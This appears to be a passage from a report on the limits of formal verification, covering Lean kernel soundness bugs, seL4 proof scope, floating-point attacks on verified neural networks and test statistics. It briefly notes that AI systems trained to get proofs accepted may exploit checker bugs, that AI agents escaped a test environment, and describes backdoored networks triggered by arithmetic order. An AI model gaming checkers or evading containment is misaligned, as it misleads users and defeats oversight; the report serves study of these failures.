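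A test in April 2026 had a similar result. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression library, in Lean, which is also a programming language. The library's main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. Kiran Gopinathan had the AI model Claude attack the library, as he describes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!). He first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up on code it knew had been verified. Claude then fuzzed the library (fed it large numbers of malformed inputs) for about 19 hours.

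After 105,823,818 executions, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. An enormous size stated in a file made a calculation wrap around, so the runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then tried to read far more data into them. Claude also found that a 156-byte file could crash the library if its stated size was several exabytes. The code that reads such archives had no theorems about it and, unlike the ordinary unzip program, did not check the stated size before using it.

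Here too the theorem held, and the false premise was that the runtime works correctly. But the clean result for the verified code is weaker evidence for the value of proofs than it seems. The main theorem is about recovering the original data, not about memory errors, and it covers only data that the library compressed itself, whereas an attacker would send something else. Lean's design prevents many memory errors even in programs with no theorems, and Claude credited Lean's type system in its own assessment. To separate the effect of the proofs from that of the language, someone would need to fuzz an unproved compression library written in Lean.

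### A privacy guarantee that was false

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a trained AI model reveals little about any one person in its training data. Take two sets of training data that differ in one person's record. For any possible observation about the trained model, the guarantee requires

P(observation with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(observation without the record) + δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers that the developer states. The smaller they are, the stronger the privacy.

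The guarantee covers every pair of data sets that differ in one record, so a single pair can refute it. An auditor trains many models with the record and many without, and looks for a test that can tell them apart. Suppose the developer claims e^ε = 2 and δ = 0, and a test comes out positive for 30% of the models trained with the record and 5% of those trained without it. The ratio is 6, which is above the claimed limit of 2, so if the auditor has trained enough models to rule out luck, the guarantee is false.

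In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited an open-source implementation of backpropagation clipping, a new training method that appeared to beat the state of the art by a factor of 30. They concluded with 99.9999999% confidence that the implementation did not satisfy the claimed privacy guarantee. An audit at that confidence level would reject a true guarantee at most once in a billion times.

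The guarantee did not hold for this program. An audit of this kind looks only at the finished models, so by itself it can't show whether the mathematics was wrong or the code failed to follow it. Tramèr and colleagues write that errors of both kinds are surprisingly common and can be very hard to detect. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes a method for narrowing down the source of an error. The method records one run of the program, audits each privacy-protecting step separately and combines the results into an overall estimate. The estimate doesn't depend on the program's own calculation of its privacy loss, but it applies only to one path through the program and one pair of inputs.

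### Errors in the proof checker

A bug in a proof checker can be worse than any of these, because it casts doubt on every theorem the checker has accepted. Lean's checker is called the kernel, and a soundness bug lets it accept a proof of a contradiction. Carneiro (2024) reports in *Lean4Lean* that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. The developers extended the kernel for Lean 4, partly to make it faster, and introduced some soundness bugs.

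Several more failures came to light in the summer of 2026. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to settle for nearly a century. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language, accepted the disproof.

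On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to a missing check in the kernel, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after his report. skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes from an account by Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, who explains that the version of nanoda that accepted the disproof had a different bug, which its developers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The disproof happened to use both bugs. De Moura calls the kernel's error an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's logical theory. The false premise was therefore that the checker accepts only genuine proofs. No theorem had been proved, so the conjecture is still open.

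In September the release notes from Lean (2026) listed three more ways to prove a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three with the company's internal AI models. Nanoda rejects the false proofs that one bug allowed, but it accepted a false proof based on another. The third bug was in the runtime, so it did not affect checkers built without the runtime.

How much this affects trust in a proof depends on who wrote it. According to the release notes, all three September bugs require deliberately constructed input. A mathematician making an honest mistake in ordinary Lean code is very unlikely to produce such input, so the notes treat the bugs as a problem for people who check proofs from untrusted sources. That group is growing because AI systems now write many proofs, and a system trained to get proofs accepted may find a soundness bug even if its user wants a genuine proof.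 Commenting on the Collatz case, de Moura said that this would keep happening (Openwall, 2026).

Lean's developers respond that independent checkers limit the damage. In slides from June, Lean (2026) named four kernels and pointed out that a disagreement between two of them exposes bugs that neither would reveal alone. A false proof has to get past every checker that the reader runs. This is strong protection against honest mistakes, since a random error is unlikely to match a bug in two separate programs. It is weaker against a deliberate search, which can look for a flaw in each checker and combine them, as happened with the Collatz disproof. Kumar believes that the overlap with nanoda's recently reported bug was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

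The checkers also need to be designed independently. Lean4Lean, the checker that Carneiro wrote in Lean itself, had the same bug as the official kernel in the Collatz case because he had copied the design of that part from the kernel. Lean's developers advise running up-to-date versions of more than one checker, and they recommend a tool called comparator for proofs whose authors may be dishonest. Comparator was enough to stop the bug that Hulin found, but Lean (2026) acknowledged that a false proof using the Collatz bug could get past it, and recommended that people who use comparator with nanoda upgrade nanoda as well.

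Another way to limit the damage is to keep the kernel small. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case with a post on his blog Machine Logic titled *Why is it all in the kernel?* He did not gloat, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too. The history of the bug supports the case for a smaller kernel, because the missing check concerned one of the features that the developers added to the kernel for Lean 4. That feature was nested inductive types, a way of defining data structures in terms of other data structures.

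A third approach is to prove the checker correct, which Carneiro has begun to do for Lean4Lean. In the process he found an error in his own earlier proof about Lean's logical theory, which was meant to show, among other things, that any two types of the same expression are equivalent. One of its technical steps was false, so this proof, unlike the Wi-Fi proof, was invalid, and Carneiro downgraded several theorems to conjectures. He still expects them to be true, and he has another way to prove Lean's consistency that does not depend on them.

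A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 relied on a mismatch between a Lean function's logical definition and its compiled code, although it looked like another kernel bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the function cuts up text, and that on an extreme input the definition gave empty text while the compiled code gave the whole original. A proof that used both results could derive a contradiction, and from that the theorem. However, Lean's list of axioms showed that the proof relied on compiled code, so a reader who printed the list would have caught it.

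### Disputes over what "proved" covers

A proof sometimes covers less than its promoters claim. In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for safety-critical uses. VIPER's promoters advertised the design as mathematically proved. The engineers had described the chip at several levels, from an abstract account of each instruction's effect down to the logic gates. To prove the whole design, someone would have had to show that each description allows only behaviour that the one above it allows, a kind of proof called refinement.

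Avra Cohn, at the University of Cambridge, completed a machine-checked proof linking the two most abstract descriptions of VIPER, and part of a proof for the next step down. The laboratory relied on other methods, including systematic simulation, for the lower levels. Cohn warned readers not to take "verified" to mean more than this. Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER, sued the ministry in 1991 over its claims about the proof. Cohn's theorem still held, and the dispute was about steps that nobody had fully proved. The company went into liquidation before a court heard the case, so no judge ruled on what "proved" should mean.

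A similar argument took place in February 2026 over libcrux, a cryptographic library with formal proofs for parts of its code. After the consultancy Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries, the maker, CE Labs, replied that no one had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software then announced three bugs, two of which it said were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM. This account comes from one side of a bitter dispute. If those two errors are real, though, both sides have a point. An error in the specification does not invalidate a proof that the code matches it, but it does leave users without a correct implementation of ML-KEM.

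### What the record supports

A valid proof can have a false conclusion only if a premise is false, so it is partly true by definition that theorems almost never fail and premises do. A developer can also describe any bug as lying outside the verified code, as the crash in Verdi's generated code illustrates. The survival of a theorem in these cases is therefore not much of an achievement. It is more informative to ask how often the premises fail and which ones.

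These cases don't show how often proved systems fail, because published failures are not a random sample. Researchers choose famous systems, journals and news sites prefer surprising results, and few people write about a proved controller that has worked for ten years. Developers also fix some bugs before anyone reports them, as Verdi's developers did with two of the 11 bugs in the shim layers of Verdi and Chapar. Estimating a failure rate would require a list of all proved systems in use, including those that have never failed, and similar scrutiny of each.

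The number of known failures also depends on how hard people look. Lean 3's perfect record may mean that its kernel was sound, or that nobody had the tools to find its bugs. The discoveries in 2026 came when people began searching with much stronger AI models, so they aren't evidence that Lean became less reliable that summer.

The two systematic studies are more useful because they covered both proved and unproved code. Yang and colleagues ran the same tests on 11 compilers, and Fonseca and colleagues searched for protocol bugs known to be common elsewhere. In both studies the proved parts did much better. This suggests that machine-checked proofs remove most of the errors they target, at least in compilers and distributed protocols. The complete systems were not necessarily safer, because a bug in the shim layer can still make a server lose its data.

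In these studies, bugs clustered where proved code met something else, such as a network, a disk or a C program that the compiler had to read. Those places are often small enough to test thoroughly. Testing alone is not enough, however, because no test of SIKE's code would have revealed that the mathematical problem it relied on was easy to solve.

| Case | What someone proved or claimed to prove | What went wrong | False or unproved premise | Did the theorem survive? |
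|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi handshake, 2017 | The key stays secret and both identities are correct | Phones reused a key stream | These properties are enough to keep traffic private | Yes |
| SIKE, 2022 | Secure if a problem about elliptic curves is hard | Two researchers solved the problem quickly | The problem is hard | Yes, but it no longer protects anyone |
| Verdi and Chapar, 2017 | Servers keep data consistent | Crashes, lost data and inconsistent replies | Network, disk and memory behave as the proof assumes | Yes |
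| IronFleet, 2017 | The server meets its specification | The verifier accepted a version that repeats requests | The specification covers everything users expect | Yes |
| CompCert, 2011 | Translation preserves a program's behaviour | Six bugs produced wrong code | The unverified front end is correct | Yes |
| lean-zip, 2026 | Decompression reverses compression | One memory error and one crash | The runtime is correct; the archive reader had no proof | Yes |
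| Backpropagation clipping, 2022 | Training satisfies a stated privacy limit | An audit measured a larger privacy loss | Either the proof or the code is wrong | Not as a claim about the program |
| Lean's logical theory, 2024 | Types of the same expression are equivalent | A technical step was false | None: the proof was invalid | No, it is now a conjecture |
| Collatz "disproof", 2026 | The Collatz conjecture is false | Two checkers accepted a false proof | The checkers accept only genuine proofs | No, there never was one |
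| Fermat "proof", 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem | Compiled code disagreed with its definition | Compiled code matches the logic | No valid proof here, though the theorem is true |
| VIPER, 1991 | The two most abstract descriptions of the chip agree | Promoters called the whole design proved | The lower levels match those above them (unproved) | Yes |

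## Claims that hold only for one design or one machine

The same program can be safe on one machine and dangerous on another, even if the proof about it is correct. An architecture-dependent claim may depend on the design (how the parts are arranged) or on the implementation (the code, compiler, settings and hardware in use).

### Design and implementation

Suppose the infusion pump draws its drug from a syringe that holds 100 ml. No session can then deliver more than 100 ml, as long as nobody refills or replaces the syringe and no other line feeds the same tube. This claim depends on a design feature, the size of the syringe. It would still hold if the maker rewrote all the code, but it would not hold if the maker started selling a 200 ml syringe.

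A common software design requires every output to pass through a single checked component. Engineers like this design because they only have to verify one small part, even if the rest of the system is full of bugs. But like Kang and Kim's monitor, it fails if any other route exists, and AI designs said to be safe by construction often have the same weakness. In July 2026, a test environment that OpenAI had validated failed to contain the AI agents running in it.

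seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, and it keeps programs apart by controlling which parts of memory each can reach. The processor enforces these limits on every program it runs, but network cards and disks can often write to memory without going through the processor. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* therefore assumes that such devices are either absent or well behaved, and tells developers to verify the drivers that control them.

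An implementation-dependent claim relies on details such as how many bits the machine uses to store a number, the order in which it does arithmetic or the version of its compiler. People overlook these details more easily because specifications and design documents rarely mention them.

### A counter that never reaches 98,000

Suppose the pump has a large drug bag instead of a syringe, so the limit depends on the controller again. The controller counts the delivered volume in microlitres (thousandths of a millilitre) and stops the motor when the count reaches 98,000. The programmer declares the counter as an "unsigned int", the C language's ordinary type for non-negative whole numbers. C doesn't fix the size of this type. On many processors it has 32 bits and can hold numbers up to 4,294,967,295. On the small processors in some Arduino boards it has 16 bits, so the counter can only reach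 65,535 before the next increment returns it to 0.

On the 16-bit processor, the counter therefore starts again from 0 after 65.536 ml. When the patient has received 98 ml, the counter reads 98,000 − 65,536 = 32,464. It never reaches 98,000, so the controller never stops the motor. On a 32-bit processor, the same source code stops the motor in time.

The pump theorem is about ordinary integers, which have no largest member, and it is valid for any processor. But one of its premises, that the controller orders a stop at 98 ml or more, is false of the 16-bit controller. Testers who only ran sessions of up to 65 ml would notice nothing wrong.

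The programmer could fix the fault by declaring a 32-bit counter. A small processor needs several instructions to update such a counter, so someone would have to confirm again that the volume check finishes within its one-second limit. An engineer can also make the counter's size a condition of the theorem. Suppose the count rises by at most 500 between checks. If one reading is below 98,000, the next is at most 98,499, so a counter that can hold 98,499 can't wrap around before the controller reads a value of 98,000 or more. Seventeen bits are enough for this, so the theorem then covers every processor with a counter of at least 17 bits.

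Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-Arduino*, demonstrate a similar fault in programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other industrial equipment. Their example is a water tank alarm. A sensor reports the water level as a number from 0 to 1,023. The program multiplies the reading by 100 to work out a percentage, and it should sound the alarm at 80% or more. With 32-bit numbers, a verifier proved that the alarm always sounds at readings of 819 and above. With 16-bit numbers, it found a counterexample at a reading of 898, when the tank is about 88% full. The product should be 89,800, but the board calculates 89,800 − 65,536 = 24,264, which the program converts to 23%. The largest signed 16-bit number, 32,767, converts to only 32%, so the alarm can never sound on this board.

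The researchers wrote this program themselves to show the problem. They also checked 123 real programs by other people and found no genuine fault of this kind. Their first check at 16 bits reported 54 of the programs as unsafe, but all of these alarms were false. The verifier had allowed sensor readings such as −32,764, which no sensor on these boards can produce. When the researchers limited every input to the range from 0 to 1,023, the false alarms disappeared, but the verifier reached no verdict on those 54 programs. It proved only 32 of the 123 free of overflow.

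The fault seems to be rare because most of these programs use on/off logic, timers and small sums. A reading of at most 1,023 overflows a signed 16-bit number only if the program makes it much larger, for example by multiplying it by 33 or more, squaring it or adding up many readings. Dantas and colleagues warn that programs with more analogue measurements may have the fault more often.

They also prove a conditional theorem that a program that passes their check is safe on a board if their description of the board has the correct number size and input ranges. They treated every whole-number input as a reading from 0 to 1,023, which would be wrong for a board with a finer sensor. They did not run the programs on a physical board.

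### From the specification to the processor

Engineers can look for gaps like this one by describing the system at several levels and proving, as nobody fully did for VIPER, that each level refines the one above. If every proof succeeds, the possible runs of the system satisfy

runs of the binary ⊆ runs of the code ⊆ runs of the design ⊆ runs the specification allows.

If the specification rules out a harmful run, every lower level does too. For the pump, the chain might look like this:

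1. The specification requires a stop order at the first check when the reading is at least 98 ml.
2. In the design, the sensor sends one pulse per microlitre, and the controller adds up the pulses and compares the total with 98,000. The engineer proves that this total always equals the reading.
3. The code stores the total in an unsigned int. The engineer now has to prove that the total always fits. The proof succeeds at 32 bits and fails at 16.
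4. The compiler turns the code into a binary, the machine instructions that the processor runs. Someone has to prove either that the compiler is correct for every program or that it translated this one correctly.
5. The processor executes the binary. Engineers can prove that a circuit diagram matches the processor's manual, but only measurement can show that a physical chip matches the diagram.

The proofs also have to fit together. The C standard is ambiguous in places, and Heiser (2026) points out that a compiler may use a different interpretation of the language from the one assumed in the proofs about the code. Those proofs may then not apply to the compiled program, even though every proof is correct.

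Many chains of proof stop at the source code. The original proof of seL4 covered its C code and assumed that the compiler, assembly code, startup code, cache management and hardware were correct (Klein 2009).

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) goes slightly further with a tool called CopilotVerifier. NASA uses the language Copilot to write monitors, programs that watch a drone's data during flight and raise an alert if something is wrong. Copilot turns each monitor into C code, which the compiler Clang translates into a form between C and machine code. CopilotVerifier proves that this form gives the same outputs as the original monitor. In tests it found several bugs in Copilot, including one that gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0.

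CopilotVerifier always runs Clang with optimisation off. At higher settings, Clang may replace a one-entry list with a single variable, and the tool can't match the resulting code to the monitor. If users switch optimisation on when they compile the monitor for the drone, the drone runs different instructions from those the tool checked. Scott and colleagues trust Clang to optimise correctly, and leave users to make sure that a different setting, version or compiler doesn't change what the program does.

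In *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake*, Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) extend the verification of a network card driver down to its machine code. They wrote the driver in Pancake, a language whose compiler has a machine-checked proof of correctness. To keep the proofs about the driver fast, their verifier treats the machine's numbers as ordinary integers and reports a failure if any calculation could overflow. The 16-bit pump counter would fail this check.

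In Zhao and colleagues' chain of proofs, no single theorem yet joins the proof about the driver to the proof about the compiler. The compiler's proof so far covers only programs that start at one fixed point, but other software can enter the driver at several. Zhao and colleagues also trust the program that translates the driver for the verifier, the linker that joins the driver to the rest of the system, and the network card, and they assume that the processor conforms to its official specification.

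### What the seL4 proofs cover

The seL4 project has proved that its kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes, a result called functional correctness. For some configurations it has also proved integrity (no program can change data without permission) and confidentiality (no program can learn information without permission). A further proof, binary correctness, extends these results to the machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

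seL4's *Verified Configurations* names a processor, a board and a settings file for each set of proofs. The project has since added two results. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. Version 16.0.0, which seL4 (2026) released in July, came with a functional correctness proof for the real-time extension on 64-bit RISC-V. The seL4 project developed this extension for systems, such as those in cars, that combine critical and less critical tasks.

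| Processor | Board | What the project has proved |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Sabre Lite | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, binary correctness |
| 32-bit Arm with floating-point support | IMX8MM-EVK | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit Arm | Jetson TX2 | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V | HiFive | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
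| 64-bit RISC-V with the real-time extension | HiFive | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit x86 | Any | Functional correctness, except for a shortcut that speeds up frequent operations |

A buyer who hears only that "seL4 is verified" can't tell which of these results applies. seL4's *Supported platforms* reserves the label "Verified" for platforms with all the proofs and marks platforms with only functional correctness "FC".

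Even on the Sabre Lite, the proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct. They also assume that the hardware works as modelled, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it runs within its rated conditions. For confidentiality, the proofs assume that the model includes every channel through which information could leak. The seL4 project acknowledges that this is false, since the model leaves out timing. The theorem is still valid, but only for the channels in the model.

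The security theorems also depend on how developers set up the system around the kernel. For example, integrity does not hold between two programs if a developer has allowed each to write to the other's memory.

The same kernel exists in verified and unverified configurations, so its history gives some evidence of how much this dependence matters. According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. People have found defects in mature configurations without proofs, such as the one for multicore processors. Even in verified configurations, they have found small defects in each kind of code that the proofs assume is correct. This record comes from the developers, and multicore code is harder to write, so the proofs may not explain the whole difference. But the bugs in other verified software, such as CompCert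 and lean-zip, were also outside the proved code.

### Floating-point arithmetic in neural networks

Proofs about neural networks can fail in a similar way because of rounding. A network that classifies images may have a robustness guarantee, which says that no change to a particular image below a certain size will alter its label. Verifiers usually prove this for a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Real networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so the order of a sum matters:

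(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

The order in which a network adds numbers depends on the software library, the processor and how many images it handles at once.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker could exploit rounding errors in a verified network. They darkened an image until a verifier only just declared the network's answer robust. They then took the permitted change that came closest to altering the label and made tiny random adjustments until rounding errors altered it. This produced images that the verifier had declared impossible. The rounding errors differed across five ways of running the same network, so the attack had to search for suitable images separately for each.

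Many verifiers now allow for their own rounding errors, so the range they calculate is sure to contain the network's exact output. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls this theoretical soundness and proves that it doesn't guarantee practical soundness, which requires the range to contain every output the network could produce when someone runs it.

One example is a sum of 512 ones, followed by 2⁵³ and then −2⁵³. Adding from left to right gives 512, the exact answer. If a computer starts with 2⁵³ instead, each 1 is lost to rounding and the total is 0. A verifier that follows the written order does not account for a total of 0. An attacker could build this sum into a network so that it misclassifies images whenever the total is 0.

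Szász and colleagues built five networks of this kind from one that recognises handwritten digits. The accuracy of two depends on the precision of the arithmetic. One got 98.11% of the digits right with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers, and the other did the reverse. The accuracy of the remaining three depends on the order of addition. On a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, one of these got 0.11% of the digits right when processing them one at a time and 98.11% when processing them ten at a time.

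The researchers then tried ten verifier set-ups on 100 images. All ten detected the easiest of the three order-based triggers and four detected the next, but none detected the hardest or the precision trigger. The hardest trigger did not go off in any of the eight environments they tried, so missing it would have done no harm there. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still detect it, because it is very hard to list every order that a complex environment might use.

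These networks all had deliberate backdoors. In an ordinary network, rounding differences are usually tiny and matter only when two labels have almost equal scores. Jia and Rinard's attack shows that an attacker can search for such cases. The problem is therefore most serious if an attacker can choose the network or its inputs.

Szász and colleagues describe what a practically sound verifier would probably need, though they did not build one. The environment would have to add numbers in a fixed order, and the verifier would have to know that order, the precision and the rounding rules. Its guarantee would hold only for that environment. Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding floating-point rounding by using networks that calculate with whole numbers. An engineer would then have to check for overflow, as with the pump.

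### Fetzer's objection

In his 1988 article "Program Verification: The Very Idea", the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof could completely guarantee how a program performs. A proof can show what follows from the rules of an abstract machine, but a program running on a physical computer is part of a causal process, and only experience can show how a causal process behaves.

The article angered many computer scientists. Ten of them wrote a joint letter the following year accusing Fetzer of misrepresenting their field, saying they did not claim that a proof about a model gave certainty about a physical machine. The logician Jon Barwise saw the dispute as part of a more general question about how mathematics applies to the world. For example, engineers' calculations of the loads on a bridge are useful even though they assume idealised beams.

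Fetzer was right that a proof alone can't establish how a physical machine will behave. The seL4 project likewise warns that some assumptions about the physical world always remain, and engineers have to validate them by other means. For example, if a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory, the predictions of the seL4 proofs no longer apply.

Proofs can still be good evidence about physical machines. An engineer can add the size of the 16-bit counter to the model, which closes what may look like an example of Fetzer's gap. The proof then still depends on a premise such as "this chip carries out its instructions as the manual describes". Everyone who uses the chip tests that premise, whatever program they run, while only the pump's users test its code. The proof therefore replaces doubt about new code with doubt about a chip that may have a long record. This argument is weaker if the chip is new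 or rare, or if it runs outside its rated temperature.

Testing has a similar gap, because an engineer who applies one pump's test results to the next pump off the production line has to assume that the two are alike in every way that affects those results.

### Stating the claim and dealing with changes

An architecture-dependent claim should name the feature or machine it depends on, the versions of everything involved, and the changes that would void it. For the pump's controller, it might read:

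*In pumps of this model with firmware 2.3, which the maker compiled with version 12 of this compiler at its lowest optimisation setting for this 32-bit processor, the controller orders a stop at the first check when the count is 98,000 or more. The claim lapses if the firmware, compiler, settings or processor changes, or if any other program can write to the counter.*

A change removes support for a claim if it could alter something that the argument uses.

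| Change to the pump | What the safety argument relied on | What the maker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A motor that coasts for longer | The motor stops within 1 second | Measure the delay and redo the calculation |
| A 16-bit processor | The counter can hold 98,499 | Use a wider counter and check the timing |
| A new compiler version or setting | The machine code does what the C code says | Check the translation again |
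| A new display program on the same processor | The volume check runs every second, and nothing else writes to the counter | Measure the timing again and show that the display program can't reach the counter |
| A different colour of casing | Nothing about the casing | Nothing |

The display program has nothing to do with the drug, so its developers might not think to tell anyone about it. A maker therefore needs a written list of premises to compare each change against. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it matters. In Szász and colleagues' test, the number of images in a batch made the difference between almost perfect accuracy and almost none, though few people would think of that number as part of a neural network's safety.

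If a proof takes little work to repeat, the maker can repeat it after every change. Zhao and colleagues' verifier takes about 20 minutes to check the whole network driver on a laptop, and CopilotVerifier runs alongside the Copilot compiler. Proofs that need much human work are harder to keep up to date. The seL4 project says that verifying the kernel still takes longer than developing it, so the kernel has more configurations than the project can verify.

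A claim can also become hard to rely on even if the system stays the same. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, researchers calculated upper limits on how long seL4's operations could take on one processor, the ARM11. Sillitoe reports in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (2026) that by about 2017 nobody could reproduce the analysis. Nobody maintained its main tool any longer, and researchers had no processor timing data they could treat as reliable. He is now rebuilding the analysis for 64-bit RISC-V. The old limits may still be correct for the ARM11, but they don't apply to newer processors.

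### When a result covers every system with the feature

A result about one system also holds for any other system that has every feature the argument relies on. The argument about the 100 ml syringe works for any pump that can draw only from one such syringe, whatever its motor or software. The argument about the counter works for any processor whose counter has at least 17 bits and rises by at most 500 between checks. In both cases, the engineer has turned a claim about one machine into a conditional theorem, and can apply it to a new machine by checking that the machine satisfies the premises.

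Compiler proofs can differ in how many programs they cover. Pancake's compiler proof covers every program that starts at the standard point and has enough memory for its stack, so a programmer can write a new program without proving anything more about its translation. CopilotVerifier proves the translation of one monitor at a time and must be run again for each new monitor.

Measurements are harder to extend to other designs. Suppose ten pump models with the same controller all stop in time. The controller may be the reason, or all ten may happen to use the same quick motor. To find out, an engineer would have to try the controller with different motors, or work out which properties of the motor the argument depends on.

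The new system must also have the feature exactly as the theorem defines it, and sharing a name or most of the design is not enough. A multicore version of seL4 shares its name and much of its code with the verified configurations, but the proofs do not cover it.

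## What a working prototype shows

Suppose the maker of the infusion pump has no theorem about it and doesn't know which of its features keep it safe. The maker does have a working prototype, which has run 1,000 trial sessions and never delivered more than 100 ml. People might conclude from this record that such a pump can be built, that the prototype worked in the cases tried, that it fails less often than some given rate, or that the pump the maker eventually sells will be safe. These conclusions need very different amounts of further support.

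### Four readings of one record

One genuine successful session is enough to show that such a pump can be built, even if later sessions fail. An observer should check that nobody was working the motor by hand and that the scales were accurate.

To show that the pump worked in the cases tried, the tester needs a reliable way to tell success from failure in every session. Weighing the fluid is enough for the pump. A flight computer is harder to judge because someone has to determine the correct output for every input. Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that this often makes a test take much longer than running the program.

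A claim that failures are rarer than some rate covers future sessions, so supporting it requires a count of the trials and some assumptions about how those trials relate to each other and to later use.

The claim that the finished pump will be safe needs a tolerable failure rate, and also a reason to expect the product to behave like the prototype. In mechanical engineering that reason is often continuity: a bracket that held 50 kg in a trial will almost certainly hold 40 kg in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that software usually lacks this continuity. It fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so a program that copes with an input of 50 may crash at 40. (Technology readiness levels, a common scale for grading prototypes, measure how close a trial came to real use, not how often the product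 will fail.)

### The 3/n rule

Let p be the probability that a session delivers too much. If the sessions are independent, the probability that n of them in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a long clean record very unlikely, so the tester can look for the rate at which the chance of a clean record drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

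p ≈ 3/n.

If the pump completes 1,000 sessions without a failure, the maker can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 0.3%. To be equally confident that the rate is at most one in a million, the maker would need about 3 million sessions without a failure. A hundred pumps running ten sessions a day would take more than eight years to complete them.

The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. It is 4.6 for 99% and 0.7 for 50%. If one of the sessions fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

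The 0.3% is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the pump could never fail or could fail once in 400 sessions. The 95% means that a pump with a failure rate above 0.3% would produce a record this clean less than 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this pump fails in fewer than 0.3% of sessions, which also depends on what the maker had reason to believe beforehand.

Fairly dangerous systems also usually produce clean records. A pump that fails once in 10,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 without a failure. Kaur does the same calculation for AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. A model that gives a harmful answer to one such prompt in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of a perfect score. A perfect score bounds the harm rate at 0.57%, or about one in 174.

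### What breaks the rule

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that later use takes place under the same conditions, and that nobody changes the system.

Suppose the maker ran the 1,000 sessions on ten pumps, with 100 sessions each. If a bad sensor causes the failures, and a pump either has one or doesn't, the sessions on each pump mostly repeat the same result. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which replaces n by

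n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. With m = 100 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 1,000 sessions are worth about 92, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 3%. If ρ is 1, the maker has really tested ten pumps, and the bound is 26%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but correlation of this kind always makes clean results more likely at a given failure rate.

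The count also depends on what is called a trial. Anthropic's published report on its AI model Claude 2 said that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Treating each prompt as one trial puts the rate between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Kaur points out that users receive responses, so the rate that matters to them is the rate per response, which can't be calculated from the report.

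Selection of cases can weaken the evidence more than correlation between trials. If all the trials used a thin fluid at room temperature, they place no limit on the failure rate with a thick fluid in a cold room. The maker may also choose which results to publish after seeing them. A pump that fails in 0.3% of sessions has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 sessions without a failure, so a maker who runs 20 such series has a 64% chance of getting at least one failure-free series to publish.

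Kaur measured how closely two sets of test prompts for AI models, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The test designers meant to imitate attackers, and the queries came from ordinary users, so this difference doesn't show that the tests are bad. Researchers would need a large collection of real attacks to check how well the prompts represent them, and Kaur knows of no public one.

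At a larger scale, even a small failure rate produces many failures. If hospitals run a million sessions a year, a failure rate of 0.3% means 3,000 overdoses. Larger scale also brings new conditions. The pump with the 16-bit counter would never have failed as long as every session stayed below 65 ml.

Later changes are especially awkward, because a responsible maker will fix any fault they find. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. To be sure that a fix added no new fault, the maker has to run the program for a long time again. Strictly speaking, the count of clean sessions restarts at zero after every change, unless the maker can show that the change doesn't affect the result.

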